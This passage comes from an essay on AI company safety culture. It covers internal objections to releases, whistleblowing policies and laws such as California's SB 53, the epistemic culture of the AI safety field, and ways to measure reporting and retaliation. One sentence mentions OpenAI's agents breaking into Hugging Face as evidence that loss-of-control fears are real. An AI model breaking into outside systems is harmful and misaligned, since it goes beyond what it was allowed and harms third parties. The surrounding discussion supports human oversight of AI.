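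The two sides are partly judging the delay by different measures. Amodei's main stated aim was better security and alignment. If Anthropic used the six weeks to make its weights much harder to steal, the delay was useful even if dangerous capabilities arrive almost as soon as they would have without it. But in that case, it did not give everyone else six extra weeks to prepare.

The delay also shows that someone at Anthropic can hold up a major project for safety reasons, which nobody at Thiokol managed to do. Zarkesh, who does not defend the company's overall record, counts the delay among several "meaningful unilateral sacrifices", along with moving many capabilities researchers to safety work. However, the chief executive announced the delay. An objection from a junior engineer would be a better test of the company's culture, and we don't know whether it would have had the same result.

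### Channels for raising concerns

An engineer whose manager dismisses her concern needs somewhere else to take it. In 2025, the AI Whistleblower Initiative's *AI Companies: Publish Your Whistleblowing Policies* called on companies to publish these policies, along with the number of reports they receive and resolve. At the time, OpenAI was the only major AI company to have published its policy, and none published outcomes. One insider told the campaign that it felt "uncomfortable to inquire" about the company's procedures. One unnamed company responded to the campaign by sending the group a cease-and-desist letter, according to The Information.

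A published whistleblowing policy can still be a poor one. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* notes that OpenAI's reporting channels run through its legal team, which would also have to defend the company against a complaint. Anthropic was then preparing to publish its own policy. The concerns a policy covers also matter. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025) includes a questionnaire for AI companies that distinguishes violations of the law, violations of a company's own safety framework, and credible safety concerns that involve no violation. The last category may be the most important in AI, because the technology changes faster than the rules.

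Until May 2024, OpenAI made departing employees sign non-disparagement agreements to keep equity they had already earned, a policy it dropped after a public outcry. The next month, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that ordinary whistleblower protections focus on illegal activity, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. They asked companies to create an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent organization, and not to punish people who go public after other channels fail.

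California already had a fairly strong whistleblower law. The state's labor code protects employees who report violations of the law to the government or within their company, according to LawAI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI* (2025), a set of comments on a state report. LawAI suggested also protecting people who reasonably believe they are reporting a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety.

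SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, did part of this when it took effect in January 2026. It protects employees who report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, even if their company has broken no law. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

SB 53's protection is narrow. It covers only employees whose work includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, so a pretraining engineer who discovers a danger may not qualify. The danger must also involve a catastrophic risk, roughly one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage in a single incident. An employee who reported that face-recognition software fails on darker skin would have to rely on older laws. SB 53 protects reports to managers, to certain colleagues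 who can investigate or fix the problem, and to state and federal authorities. It doesn't list outside evaluators, so it might not have protected the OpenAI researchers' conversations with METR even if their account is correct.

At the federal level, Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with sponsors from both parties. It would protect AI workers who report serious dangers as well as violations of the law. LawAI thinks bipartisan appeal gives whistleblower protections a real chance of passing. But if Congress doesn't pass the bill before its term ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to introduce it again.

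There is hardly any public evidence of how often staff use these channels. Debevoise's *Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* (2026), a law firm's guide, predicts that public distrust of AI will make whistleblowing more likely. SB 53 requires California's attorney general to publish anonymized information about employees' reports every year, starting in 2027. A low number of reports could mean that the companies have few serious problems, that they fix them internally, or that their employees are afraid to report them.

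### Whose idea of harm?

Hiring people who worry about AI could also make a company worse at noticing some problems. In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) argue that much of the AI safety field grew out of effective altruism and longtermism, the view that influencing the long-term future is a key moral priority. They describe how people in the field reinforce one another's ideas through online forums, career advice, forecasting and prize competitions, then carry those ideas into companies and government. If this account is right, a company could fill its safety team with people who all worry deeply about losing control of AI but never ask whether a product treats Black users fairly.

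Zarkesh's experience lends this some support. Biases are particularly hard to recognize, Zarkesh writes, among intelligent and well-intentioned people who share them.

One reply is that a close-knit community can still be right. Earthquake scientists also train together and read the same journals, and that is no reason to ignore them. The fear of AI systems escaping human control looked less speculative after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face than it did in 2024. The staff's concerns also seem broader than the criticism implies. Comments on the July statement mention cyberattacks, technology that serves the public interest, and whether society can adapt in time. *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2025) reviews research on AI safety and finds a great deal of work on practical problems with existing systems, although it also warns that framing the field around existential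 risk can exclude researchers with other concerns.

These replies defend the field's beliefs better than they defend a company's hiring. Even if loss of control is the greatest danger, a team that looks only for that will miss other harms. A company could test for this by giving its safety staff a product with several hidden flaws, such as a security hole, a privacy leak and a higher error rate for one ethnic group, and seeing which ones they find.

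### What a company could measure

The number of concerns that staff report is the easiest measure to collect, but also the easiest to misread, because it can rise when safety culture improves. When Denmark protected air traffic controllers who reported problems, for example, the number of reports shot up. A company would also need to know how many problems its staff noticed, which it could learn from an anonymous survey. Suppose 200 employees say they saw a serious safety problem in the past year and 50 say they reported it. If 200 see one again the next year and 100 report it, the number of reports has doubled because staff have become more willing to speak. Publishing only the number of reports would make the company look worse and tempt managers to discourage reporting.

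The company should also record what happened to each concern, including how long it took to get an answer and whether it changed a training run, release or product. Some objections are mistaken, so not every one should change a decision. But if staff raised 80 serious concerns in a year and none of them changed anything, the channel is probably only for show. When managers overrule an objection, they could write down their reasons and what evidence would change their minds, so that a reviewer can check their reasoning later.

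To measure retaliation, a company could track the pay, promotions and departures of people who raised concerns for two years after they spoke up, and compare them with those of similar colleagues. Counting formal complaints would miss too much, because a manager can punish someone subtly, for example by assigning her dull projects. Someone outside the management chain should hold the records, because a vindictive manager could use them to target people who objected. The comparison will often involve few people, and it will leave out those who stayed silent out of fear, which is another reason to run the anonymous survey.

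Finally, staff could estimate how concerned their colleagues are. A company should ask for percentages, which Abdalla and colleagues didn't do in their survey of computing students. If 60% of employees would support delaying a release to finish its safety tests, but they guess on average that only 30% of their colleagues would, many are probably keeping quiet because they think they are in the minority. The company could easily correct that impression by telling staff the result.

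Employees may not answer a survey honestly if their employer runs it. The AI Whistleblower Initiative runs an anonymous survey of AI insiders, but people choose whether to take part and don't have to name their company, so it has the same problem as the press reports. Amodei says that Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders with roughly the same access as employees. These evaluators could survey a random sample of staff and compare the answers with the company's records of concerns and decisions. They would need the right to publish the results without the company's permission.
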